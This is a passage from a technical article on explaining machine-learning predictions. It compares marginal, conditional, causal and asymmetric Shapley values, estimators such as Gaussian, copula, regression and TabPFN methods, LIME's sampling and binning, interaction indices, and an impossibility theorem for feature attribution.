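Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values in 2019, which use conditional replacement and average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. Heskes and colleagues show that restricting the orders and replacing conditioning with intervention are separate choices, which an analyst can combine. Their formulas give the following attributions for the first worked example, in which the model uses only $x_1$.

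| Relation between the features | Causal | Asymmetric conditional | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| A hidden factor causes both | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | (1, 0) |
| Each affects the other | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) |

The ordinary marginal and conditional values would be (1, 0) and (0.55, 0.45) in all four rows, since neither uses any causal information.

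Restricting the orders can make the scores fragile. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the prediction is 1, each feature gets 0.25. If the analyst declares that $x_1$ precedes $x_2$, even though neither affects the other, the asymmetric scores become 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$.

The causal version can also extrapolate. If a hidden factor causes both features, setting one by hand leaves the other unchanged, just as in marginal replacement. The applicant's real income is such a factor for the lender's two columns. Overwriting one column would not alter the other, so the causal attributions would again be (2, 0) and (22, −20). Where causal knowledge would change the attributions, someone has to supply it, but for most datasets with many features nobody knows the full causal structure.

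### What the software computes

Kernel SHAP uses marginal replacement. TreeSHAP, the fast version for decision trees and their ensembles, has an interventional method and a path-dependent method. Gnasso reports that its recent releases default to the interventional method, which is marginal replacement. This method needs a background dataset, so a user who supplies only the model gets the path-dependent method instead.

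The path-dependent method follows each tree and, at a split on a missing feature, weights the branches by the share of training rows that took each one. Kumar and colleagues class it as a conditional method but note that it cannot credit features the model doesn't use, because the trees contain no information about them. Scott Lundberg, who created SHAP, told Sundararajan and Najmi in an email that the method implicitly assumes a feature distribution "generated by the tree". When Frye and colleagues applied TreeSHAP to their drug data, its scores roughly followed the marginal values but gave more credit to the most predictive feature, on which trees tend to split first. Users should therefore not treat path-dependent scores as true conditional values.

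Research papers often favor conditional Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional formulation standard in Shapley-based explanation. *shapr* (2025), which describes an R and Python package for computing conditional values, warns that marginal values can be misleading when features are highly dependent. A user who reads such a paper and then runs SHAP with its default settings may compute a different quantity from the one the paper defines, and the resulting plot will not indicate this.

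## Estimating conditional Shapley values

Conditional Shapley values require, for every set of known features, the model's average output over cases that share the known values. With $M$ features there are $2^M$ sets, and all but the empty and full sets need their own conditional expectation. That means 1,022 expectations for 10 features and about 268 million for 28.

The number of sets is a problem for marginal Shapley values too, and Kernel SHAP reduces it by sampling. It treats the scores $\phi_j$ as the coefficients of a regression and minimises

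$$\sum_{S}k(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2,\qquad k(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

If the sum includes every set, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. The weights $k(S)$ are very unequal. With ten features, a set of one feature has 70 times the weight of a set of five. Kernel SHAP therefore samples sets in proportion to their weights and leaves out most of those with small weights.

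Few datasets contain enough rows that match a given applicant on several features at once, so a method has to estimate what such rows would look like. Only the conditional version has this second difficulty, and sampling doesn't help with it.

### Extending Kernel SHAP

*Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) keeps Kernel SHAP's regression and changes only how it fills in missing features. It proposes four ways to draw the missing values from an estimated conditional distribution.

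The first assumes that the features are jointly normal. The missing features are then also normal given the known ones, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S|S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S|S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training data. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the method draws the missing $x_1$ from a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and variance 0.19.

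The second uses a Gaussian copula, so it applies the same formulas to the features' normal scores. Each feature can then have any distribution, but the dependence between features must still be Gaussian.

The third, the empirical method, assumes no particular distribution. It gives each training row $i$ a weight that depends on its distance from the case to explain, measured only on the known features:

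$$w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad D_i^2=\frac{(x_S-x_{i,S})^{\top}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-x_{i,S})}{|S|}.$$

The method combines the known values with each nearby row's values for the missing features, runs the model on the result, and takes the weighted average of the outputs. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how close a row has to be to count. The average is noisy when $\sigma$ is small, because it depends on a few rows, while a large $\sigma$ includes rows that don't resemble the case. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the method becomes ordinary Kernel SHAP. Aas and colleagues either chose $\sigma$ with a statistical criterion, which was slow, or fixed it at 0.1.

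The empirical method worked well when few features were known and poorly when many were. With many known features, even the nearest row is far away. If the nearest row is at a distance of 0.5 and the next at 0.6, then with $\sigma=0.1$ the nearest gets about 245 times the weight of the next, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one row. The fourth method therefore uses the empirical approach for sets of up to three known features and the Gaussian or copula approach for larger sets.

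### Errors in simulated data

Aas and colleagues simulated data from known distributions so that they would know the correct Shapley values. Their three-feature tests combined two outcome formulas, a plain sum and a sum of step functions, with three feature distributions. The distributions were normal, skewed with heavy tails, and a mixture of two separate clusters. They fitted a linear regression to the plain sum and boosted trees to the step functions. For each test, they used ten training sets of 2,000 rows and explained 1,000 cases in total.

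In the simplest test, the outcome was $x_1+x_2+x_3$ plus noise, and the features were normally distributed with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair. Kernel SHAP was accurate when the features were independent, but all the new methods were more accurate once $\rho$ exceeded 0.05.

For this linear model, the size of the error follows from the definitions. The conditional score of $x_1$ differs from the marginal one by

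$$\frac{\rho(3+2\rho)}{3(1+\rho)}\left(x_1-\frac{x_2+x_3}{2}\right).$$

| Correlation | Average error of the marginal score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.98 | 0.11 |

For comparison, the average size of a marginal score is 0.80. The error falls again at high correlations because the three features then have nearly equal values in every case. Their coefficients are equal too, so both methods give them nearly equal scores. If a model used only one of two correlated features, the error would keep growing with the correlation, up to 0.40.

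These are errors only for someone who wants conditional values, since Kernel SHAP's scores are correct under the marginal definition.

The Gaussian method was usually best for normally distributed features, but the empirical methods were best for the two clusters. Path-dependent TreeSHAP was only slightly better than Kernel SHAP in two of the three tests with boosted trees and worse in the third.

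The hardest test had ten features with skewed, heavy-tailed distributions and an outcome made of step functions.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical and copula combined | 0.236 |
| Empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

The best combination reduced the error by 83%. Oddly, the plain Gaussian method beat the copula on features that were far from normal, even though the copula makes weaker assumptions.

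Aas and colleagues also explained a boosted-tree model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. The combined method and Kernel SHAP gave largely similar scores to two features that were almost independent of the rest, but very different scores to two that were not. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most according to the combined method lowered it most according to Kernel SHAP. Nobody knows the correct scores for this customer, so the example shows only that the choice of method can reverse an explanation.

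### Trees and autoencoders

In 2020, Annabelle Redelmeier, Martin Jullum and Kjersti Aas proposed using conditional inference trees for data that include categorical features such as occupation. These trees also serve as samplers for conditional permutation. For each set $S$, the method grows a tree that predicts all the missing features from the known ones. At each node, it splits on the known feature most strongly associated with the missing features, or stops if no association is significant. The case to explain falls into one leaf, and the method draws whole sets of missing values from the training rows in that leaf.

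If the dataset is too small for the tests to detect a real dependence, the tree never splits. Its only leaf then contains every row, so the method reduces to marginal replacement.

A variational autoencoder can replace the thousands of separate trees with one neural network. The training algorithm hides a random selection of features in each row, and the network learns to produce plausible values for them. When the method explains a prediction, one part of the network turns the known features into a distribution over a few latent variables. The method draws from this distribution, and another part turns each draw into values for the missing features. Because the training covers many patterns of missing features, the same network works for any set of known features.

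### Regression on the model's outputs

*shapr* also includes methods that estimate the conditional expectation by regression instead of generating missing values. Among predictions of the model's output from the known features, the conditional expectation has the smallest expected squared error. These methods can therefore run the model once on each training row and fit a regression that predicts the outputs from the features in $S$.

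For the imaginary lender, regressing the risk scores on the loan amount gives the exact conditional values without requiring the model to score loans that don't exist.

Separate regression fits a new regression for every set, so 14 features require 16,382 regressions. Surrogate regression fits only one, after copying each training row once per set, blanking out the missing features, and adding indicators for which ones are missing. With three features, each row becomes six. With 14 features, 30,000 rows would become almost 500 million, so in practice the method has to sample from them.

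*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* recommends parametric methods, such as the Gaussian one, when the analyst knows the distribution almost exactly. Otherwise it recommends either a generative method, such as an autoencoder, or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. Regressions often take long to train but explain cases quickly, while sampling methods are usually quicker to set up but slower for each explanation. A bank that explains thousands of decisions a day may therefore prefer regression.

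### Cohorts of real cases

*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) also avoids artificial inputs, such as a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic. For each feature, the analyst decides which people count as similar to the person in question. The value of a set $S$ is the average prediction for everyone similar on all the features in $S$. Each additional feature narrows this group, or cohort, and the Shapley formula divides the total change in the average among the features.

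For the applicant who wants to borrow 10,000 euros and repay 300 a month, the cohorts are the customers with the same loan amount, those with the same repayment, and those with both. The scores are the same as the conditional ones calculated earlier.

Continuous features are harder to handle because cohorts can become very small. Suppose a fifth of all people count as similar on any one feature and the features are independent. In a dataset of 10,000 people, about three others are similar on five given features, and usually nobody else is similar on ten. When nobody else is similar, the cohort's average is just the person's own prediction. If each feature alone is enough to identify the person, every feature gets the same score, as with Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes data. A looser definition of similarity keeps the cohorts larger, but the average prediction for people who are similar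 on every feature may then differ from the prediction being explained.

### Tabular foundation models

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (February 2026), Lars Olsen and Dennis Christensen ran the regressions with TabPFN, a neural network trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a new table's training rows as part of its input and makes predictions without further training, so separate regression no longer requires fitting thousands of models.

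Olsen and Christensen first simulated eight normally distributed features and an outcome with nonlinear effects and interactions, using 1,000 training rows and 250 cases to explain. TabPFN had the lowest error of the regression methods. It also had lower error than the methods that generate missing values with trees or autoencoders when the correlation between neighbouring features was 0.5 or 0.9, but not when the features were independent. Parametric methods were the most accurate overall, unsurprisingly, since the features were normal. They became much less accurate when the data came from a different distribution.

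By default, TabPFN averages eight predictions made from slightly altered inputs. Using only one reduced the total run time from 210 to 64 seconds with little loss of accuracy.

They then used five real datasets, for which nobody knows the true conditional values. To compare methods, they measured how well each estimate $\hat v$ predicts the model's actual output. This works because

$$E[(f(X)-\hat v(S))^2]=E[(f(X)-v(S))^2]+E[(v(S)-\hat v(S))^2].$$

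The first term on the right doesn't depend on the method, so a lower total means a better estimate. But that term is unknown, and it can make a large difference in accuracy look small.

The table shows this measure, averaged over all sets, with run times in brackets. For TabPFN, it shows the best version for separate regression, except on Adult, where it shows a faster version that had the same score.

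| Dataset | Features | Ignoring dependence | TabPFN | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numeric features | 7 | 8.679 | 1.135 (2 minutes) | 1.169, projection pursuit (2 minutes) |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | 9.144 | 1.142 (4 minutes) | 1.180, autoencoder (12 hours) |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.125 (12 minutes) | 0.126, linear regression (2 seconds) |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.129 (29 minutes) | 0.071, random forest (9 hours) |
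| Adult | 14 | 0.041 | 0.029 (11 hours) | 0.026, boosted trees |

The numeric features of the abalones (a kind of shellfish) have an average correlation of 0.89. Ignoring this dependence gives a total of 8.679. The unknown first term can hardly exceed TabPFN's total of 1.135, so at least 87% of the 8.679 is estimation error.

Olsen and Christensen highlight the drop in running time from 12 hours to 4 minutes on the full Abalone data, though they caution that TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older methods on ordinary processors. Projection pursuit regression, which adds up functions of weighted sums of the features, is a more informative comparison. It scored 1.185, almost as good as the autoencoder, in under four minutes on an ordinary processor. The model being explained was also a projection pursuit regression, which supports the advice to match the estimation method to the model.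 A similar match explains why linear regression did so well on Diabetes, where the model was linear.

On the Wine data, the model was a random forest, whose output changes in jumps. Most versions of TabPFN scored between 0.142 and 0.145, about the same as a method that ignores dependence. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based regression on Wine and Adult, which understates the difference on Wine.

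TabPFN was also a poor surrogate when it had to treat whole columns as missing, probably because its training data contained few such tables. Showing it examples with missing columns helped, but its input was limited to 50,000 rows. With 14 features, that is only about three examples for each possible set of missing columns.

### How poor estimates bring impossible inputs back

Methods that generate missing values run the model on the completed rows. If the estimated distribution is wrong, some of these rows are off-distribution, and the scores again depend on how the model extrapolates.

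For example, the Gaussian method treats the sine and cosine of a random angle as independent because their correlation is zero. If the sine is 0.95, the cosine must be about 0.31 or −0.31, but the method can easily draw a cosine of 0.9. The copula method has the same problem. An empirical method with a large bandwidth does too, because it also uses rows with very different sines.

*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) replaces missing values with their conditional mean by default, using a Gaussian approximation, because this gives less variable estimates than sampling. When the model isn't linear, this can introduce another error, even if the conditional mean is estimated perfectly. For the lender's large loans, the mean repayment is 800 euros, an amount that no customer pays. The model gives this fictitious loan a score of 67, while the real large loans have an average score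 of 72.

Regression and cohort methods run the model only on real rows, so they cannot reintroduce this kind of extrapolation. Their errors come from averaging over cases that are too different. A regression that is too smooth for a jagged model, as on the Wine data, gives inaccurate scores even though the model never receives an impossible input. Analysts can detect both kinds of error with the measure used for the real datasets, which compares every estimate with the model's actual outputs.

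### Confidence intervals

Even a good estimator gives scores that vary from sample to sample. Burk and colleagues included conditional Shapley importance in their software but left out its confidence intervals, because nobody had established how often such intervals contain the true value. Gnasso (September 2026) proposes intervals for a global score based on

$$V(S)=-E\bigl[(f(X)-v(S))^2\bigr].$$

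This value is minus the variance of the predictions when no features are known, and it rises to zero when all are known. The Shapley formula divides this increase among the features.

The method splits the data into folds and, for each fold, fits a Gaussian copula to the other folds. It then samples missing values from the copula and averages the model's outputs to estimate $v(S)$. Squaring the error of a noisy average would overstate the error, so the method computes two independent averages and multiplies their errors.

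With 500 rows and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of repetitions. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, this coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. In a further simulation, more data reduced coverage for the first of these features, from 76% with 500 rows to 46% with 2,000.

Gnasso attributes this to near-collinearity, which makes the conditional distributions hard to estimate, and says that the estimator is still consistent (it converges to the true value). A consistent estimator should normally become less variable as the sample grows, but between 500 and 2,000 rows the standard deviation of the estimates fell only from 0.51 to 0.46, while the reported standard error halved from 0.29 to 0.15.

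A simpler explanation is that the method averages over only 30 random orders of the features. In this simulation, the first feature adds 8.41 if it comes before its correlated partner and 0.76 if it comes after, and the true score, 4.585, is the average of the two. Suppose each of the three folds draws its own 30 orders and uses them for all its rows. Chance variation in how often the first feature precedes its partner would then give the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.40, however many rows there are. Combining this with the reported standard errors gives 0.50 for 500 rows and 0.43 for 2,000, close to the observed 0.51 and 0.46.

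If this is the cause, using more orders would fix it, and five features have only 120 possible orders. Gnasso notes that sampling at least as many orders as rows would make this error negligible, but his check on the number of orders used independent features, for which the order makes no difference. Until someone repeats the test with more orders, users should not trust these intervals for strongly correlated features. Gnasso recommends scoring such features as a group or estimating the standard error by resampling the data.

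The intervals also assume that the copula is right. Gnasso simulated two features that depend on each other most strongly at low values, a pattern that a Gaussian copula cannot represent. The two features' scores were off by about 0.1 in opposite directions, and the coverage of their intervals fell to 80% and 88%.

### Whether the methods scale

El Hamdi and colleagues say that conditional methods are accurate but too inefficient for high-dimensional data. Their tests don't establish this, because the largest has 15 features and none includes any of the conditional estimators described here.

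Results on computing time are mixed. Aas and colleagues report that their combined method takes no longer than Kernel SHAP if the bandwidth is fixed. On the Wine data, a separate regression with boosted trees took under two hours on an ordinary processor, while the method that ignores dependence took four. The regression also reduced the measured error from 0.145 to 0.082. It was faster because it ran the random forest only once per training row, while the other method ran it on many artificial rows for every set of features.

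The results on the Adult dataset are less encouraging. TabPFN took about 11 hours to explain 162 predictions, or four minutes each. The version that averages eight predictions took three days, which Olsen and Christensen compare with 35 days for tree-based regression. These times are for all 16,382 feature sets, and sampling would reduce them.

Gnasso samples feature orders instead of computing every set of features, and considers his method practical for a few dozen features. Beyond about 100, even fitting the more flexible copulas takes a lot of computation without simplifications, and beyond a few hundred he recommends grouping correlated features. Treating each group as one player reduces the number of sets. With the 12 groups that Aas and colleagues formed from their 28 features, it would be 4,096 instead of 268 million, but they scored the features individually and added up the scores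 afterwards, so they didn't save this computation.

With many features, accuracy is a more serious problem than speed. The Gaussian formulas are fast for almost any number of features but can be badly wrong, while flexible methods need far more data as the number of known features grows. Aas and colleagues could compare their scores with the true ones for at most ten features, and Olsen and Christensen for at most eight.

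## Three linearity assumptions and where they fail

A method can account for dependence between features and still treat the model as linear, as Corr-SHAP does when it replaces missing values with their conditional mean. "Linear" has three meanings in work on feature attribution, and a method can assume one kind of linearity without the others.

A model is linear in its inputs if it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, as the heating-bill formula does. An explanation is additive if it gives each feature one score and adds the scores to approximate the prediction, whether or not the model is linear. An attribution method obeys the sum rule if each feature's score for the sum of two models equals its score for the first model plus its score for the second.

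### Treating the model as linear

Suppose a model squares its only input, $f(x) = x^2$, and the input is standard normal. At $x = 1$ the prediction is 1. The average prediction is also 1, so a method that subtracts the average prediction gives the feature a score of 0. A method that subtracts the prediction at the mean input, $f(0) = 0$, gives it a score of 1.

The gap between the two scores is $E[f(X)] - f(E[X])$, which is zero for a linear model. For a smooth model, it is roughly half the second derivative times the feature's variance, so it grows with the model's curvature and the data's spread. Both scores are correct, since 0 means that this prediction is average and 1 means that it is higher than the prediction for an average input. The problem arises when a user wants the first score but computes the second to save time.

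Gradient times input, a method for neural networks and other differentiable models, multiplies each feature's value by the model's slope at the input. For the square it gives 2 × 1 = 2. All three methods would give 3 for the linear model $3x$ at the same input, but for the square they give 0, 1 and 2.

Using the slope at one point is especially misleading when a model saturates. Suppose a spam filter's score rises with the number of suspicious links in a message and reaches its maximum at one link:

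$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model that uses ReLU scores a message by its number of links, $x$, giving 0 for no links and 1 for two. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, because a small change in $x$ leaves the score at 1. Gradient times input therefore gives the links no credit, although they raised the score from 0 to 1.

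The constants in the formula make this possible. In a ReLU network without constant terms, doubling all the inputs doubles the output, and the gradient-times-input scores add up exactly to the output. Sarpong and Commey note that on such networks, gradient times input gives the same scores as one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes scores backwards through a network.

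DeepLIFT also passes scores backwards, but it compares each unit's value with its value at a reference input. It replaces each non-linear unit with a straight line between the two values and uses the line's slope instead of the gradient. If the reference is a message with no links, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the slope is 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and the links get 0.5 × 2 = 1.

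DeepLIFT's scores always add up to the difference from the reference prediction, but the straight lines can still divide that difference misleadingly. Suppose the filter also counts suspicious attachments, so that $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, and a message has two links and one attachment.

| Method, with reference (0, 0) | Links | Attachment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
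| DeepLIFT | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Either the links or the attachment alone would produce the maximum score, so their Shapley values are equal. DeepLIFT's line has a slope of one third, as if each link and attachment had added a third of a point.

The match between DeepLIFT and SHAP also breaks down when the model is non-linear. If half of all messages have no links and half have two, the mean is one link, which is already enough for a score of 1. DeepLIFT with the mean as its reference then attributes 0 to the links in a two-link message, while averaging over the messages gives 0.5.

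Lundberg and Lee describe DeepLIFT's rules as intuitive but chosen heuristically. Their alternative, Deep SHAP, calculates SHAP values for each small component of a network, such as a unit that returns the largest of its inputs, and converts them into slopes. It then multiplies the slopes along the network as DeepLIFT does, so it still treats the components as linear when it combines them.

### How LIME fits a linear surrogate

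LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, assumes only that a linear function can imitate the model near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any classifier. To explain the classification of a document, LIME first lists the document's words and makes many copies with randomly chosen words deleted. It runs the model on every copy and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Finally, it fits a linear surrogate $g$ that minimises

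$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i')\bigr)^2,$$

where $z_i$ is a copy, $z_i'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words it keeps, and $\pi_i$ is its weight. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a limited number of words before the final fit. Their coefficients are the scores. For images, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Such explanations can reveal real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

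They also acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the model's predictions on the perturbed copies and showing the result to the user.

Tabular LIME generates new rows because deleting a value from a table is harder than deleting a word from a text. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses how the default software does this. The software divides each feature's range into four bins with equal numbers of training rows. For every new row, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value within that bin from a truncated normal distribution. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each feature falls in the same bin as in the case being explained.

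The sampler's only information about the training data is the bin limits, means and standard deviations of each feature. These don't show which values occur together, so it samples each feature independently. The lender's two income columns are always equal, but three quarters of the invented rows would put the two incomes in different bins. The model has to extrapolate to these rows, as it does under marginal replacement.

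The weights do little to limit this. With the default bandwidth, which Garreau and von Luxburg give as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features, a row that differs from the case in every bin still has about half the weight of a row that matches it in every bin. When the weights are nearly equal, the coefficient of feature $j$ is approximately

$$\frac{p}{p-1}\bigl(E[f(x) \mid \text{same bin for } j] - E[f(x)]\bigr),$$

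where $p$ is the number of bins and the averages run over the invented rows. Despite its name, then, default tabular LIME mostly measures how one feature's bin changes the average prediction across the whole range of the others.

### When LIME keeps or loses a feature

For a linear model, each coefficient in the surrogate is proportional to the model's weight, and a feature the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero. LIME therefore agrees with marginal replacement in the dispute over unused features. For the lender's model $11x_1 - 10x_2$, LIME's scores for the two income columns would be in the ratio 11 to −10.

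However, the coefficient also depends on the bins. If the model's weight is $\lambda_j$ and the average sampled value in bin $b$ is $\mu_b$, the coefficient is

$$\lambda_j\Bigl(\mu_{\text{own}} - \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b \neq \text{own}} \mu_b\Bigr),$$

where "own" is the bin that contains the case. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and its value in this case is 1. With four bins, the value falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose average is 2.5. The other three averages are −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, so the coefficient is about $3.3\lambda_j$. With five bins, the value falls in the bin from −2 to 2, whose average is 0, and the averages of the others also cancel out to 0. The coefficient is then zero however large $\lambda_j$ is.

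Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model with ten features. Every coefficient fell to nearly zero when they changed the number of bins from four to five. LIME also gives the same explanation for all cases that share the same bins, so its scores can't add up to the model's prediction for each of them.

A simplified version of tabular LIME can lose a feature in another way. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) assumes normally distributed data and weights the new rows by the distance between actual values instead of by matching bins. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, whose weights are equal in size, this version gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 with a bandwidth of 1. With a bandwidth of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation while the first remained.

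In the default version, the bandwidth does not affect the explanation's coefficients when the model is linear, but it can when the model is non-linear. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a model of wine data, one coefficient changed sign as they varied the bandwidth. They also state that all coefficients approach zero as the bandwidth shrinks, but this contradicts their own formula for linear models. The zeros in their experiment probably come from the software's ridge penalty, which outweighs the data when almost every row has a tiny weight.

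### What one score per feature cannot express

Even a perfectly fitted additive explanation cannot represent an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. A simple example is exclusive-or, a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. For the input (1, 0), changing either value alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, but changing both leaves it at 1.

A linear regression on the four possible rows gives both inputs a slope of zero, because each input raises the output half the time and lowers it the other half. LIME's weights change the slopes but cannot solve the problem. In the table below, a positive score means that the input's current value raises the output.

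| Surrogate at (1, 0) | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Output it predicts if both inputs change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Default LIME weights | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Weights concentrated near (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With the default weights, the surrogate explains only about 5% of the variation in the output, so Ribeiro and colleagues' check would reveal the poor fit. Concentrating the weights makes the fit almost perfect, because the row with both inputs changed then has very little weight. The check would not flag a problem, even though the surrogate predicts −1 for that row.

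That prediction is also not a valid probability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that LIME fits an unbounded function to outputs that lie between 0 and 1. Fitting the log odds instead would remove the mismatch, but the coefficients would then describe changes in log odds, which are harder to relate to the decision. A purely additive surrogate could not represent exclusive-or in either case.

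At (1, 0), each input has a Shapley value of 0.25. The values add up to the difference between the prediction, 1, and the average, 0.5. However, the additive model $0.5 + 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ has the same prediction, average and Shapley values. In that model, changing one input lowers the output to 0.5 and changing both lowers it to 0. A user can't tell from the scores which of the two models is being explained.

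Interaction indices add a score for each pair of features. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-2)!}{(|F|-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S),$$

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

The quantity $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ is the effect of adding both features minus the effects of adding each alone. For exclusive-or it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, while for the additive model it is 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0. SHAP interaction values split each pair's index equally between its two features. A feature's main effect is its Shapley value minus its shares of these indices. For exclusive-or, both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for the whole 0.5. For the additive model, the main effects are 0.25 each and there is no interaction.

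Pairwise scores can misrepresent interactions among three or more features. If a model returns 1 when an odd number of three fair binary inputs are 1, knowing any two inputs doesn't help predict the output. Yet at an input where the output is 1, every pair gets an index of 0.25 and every feature gets a main effect of about −0.08. These scores spread a three-way interaction over pairwise and single-feature terms, which makes it look simpler than it is. Adding a score for every possible group of features would be exact but rarely practical.

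When features are dependent, the interaction between them also depends on the choice of value function. In the earlier example where the model returns $x_1$ and the correlation is 0.9, marginal replacement gives the pair an interaction of zero. Conditional replacement gives 1 − 1 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9, even though the model uses only one feature, because the two features share information.

Another remedy is to change the surrogate. *FAT Forensics* (2019), which describes a Python toolbox, replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a small decision tree that gives logical conditions instead of weights. A tree with two levels can represent exclusive-or exactly, but a common tree-growing algorithm may fail to find that tree because the first split alone doesn't improve the fit.

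### The sum rule and an impossibility theorem

Marginal Shapley values satisfy the sum rule, and so does LIME, apart from random variation in its samples. Garreau and von Luxburg show this for LIME on tabular data, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows it for text. The rule is convenient because it makes a random forest's explanation the average of its trees' explanations.

Some methods combine a form of this rule with completeness, the requirement that the scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline distribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such methods cannot guarantee better results than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves near an input.

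The linearity condition used by Bilodeau and colleagues is narrower than the sum rule. It applies only to models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, and requires each feature to get the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. SHAP with marginal replacement satisfies the condition, and so does integrated gradients, which averages a model's slope along a line from a baseline to the input. Conditional Shapley values do not, because they can give a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't use. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but leave the proof to future work.

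The proof uses the fact that, in a model with one feature, completeness requires the feature's score to equal $f(x) - E[f(X)]$. This score depends on the model's behaviour across the whole baseline distribution, so someone can produce any score by changing the model only far from $x$.

In this example, half of the flats in a dataset measure 50 square metres and half measure 90. Three models predict a flat's heating bill from its area alone, and each model's predictions follow straight lines between the points in the table. We explain the predictions for a flat of 90 square metres.

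| Model | Bill at 50 m² | Bill at 85 m² | Bill at 90 m² | Bill at 95 m² | Score for the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 170 | 180 | 190 | 40 |
| B | 100 | 190 | 180 | 170 | 40 |
| C | 180 | 170 | 180 | 190 | 0 |

Models A and B give the area the same score, but a slightly larger flat has a higher bill in A and a lower one in B. Models A and C are identical near 90 square metres but give the area different scores. We therefore cannot conclude from a score of 40 that the bill rises with the area, or from a score of 0 that the area has no effect.

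Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem as a limit on hypothesis tests. A user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near $x$, such as rising or falling with feature $j$, and decides from the scores alone. Call the probability of a correct answer specificity when the first behaviour is true and sensitivity when the second is true, taking the worst case over all models in each group. For every such test,

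$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and always giving the first answer achieves 1 and 0.

The theorem also requires some of the baseline distribution to lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as the flats of 50 square metres do. The class of possible models must also include ones that combine either local behaviour with straight lines of any slope elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not because their slope is the same everywhere.

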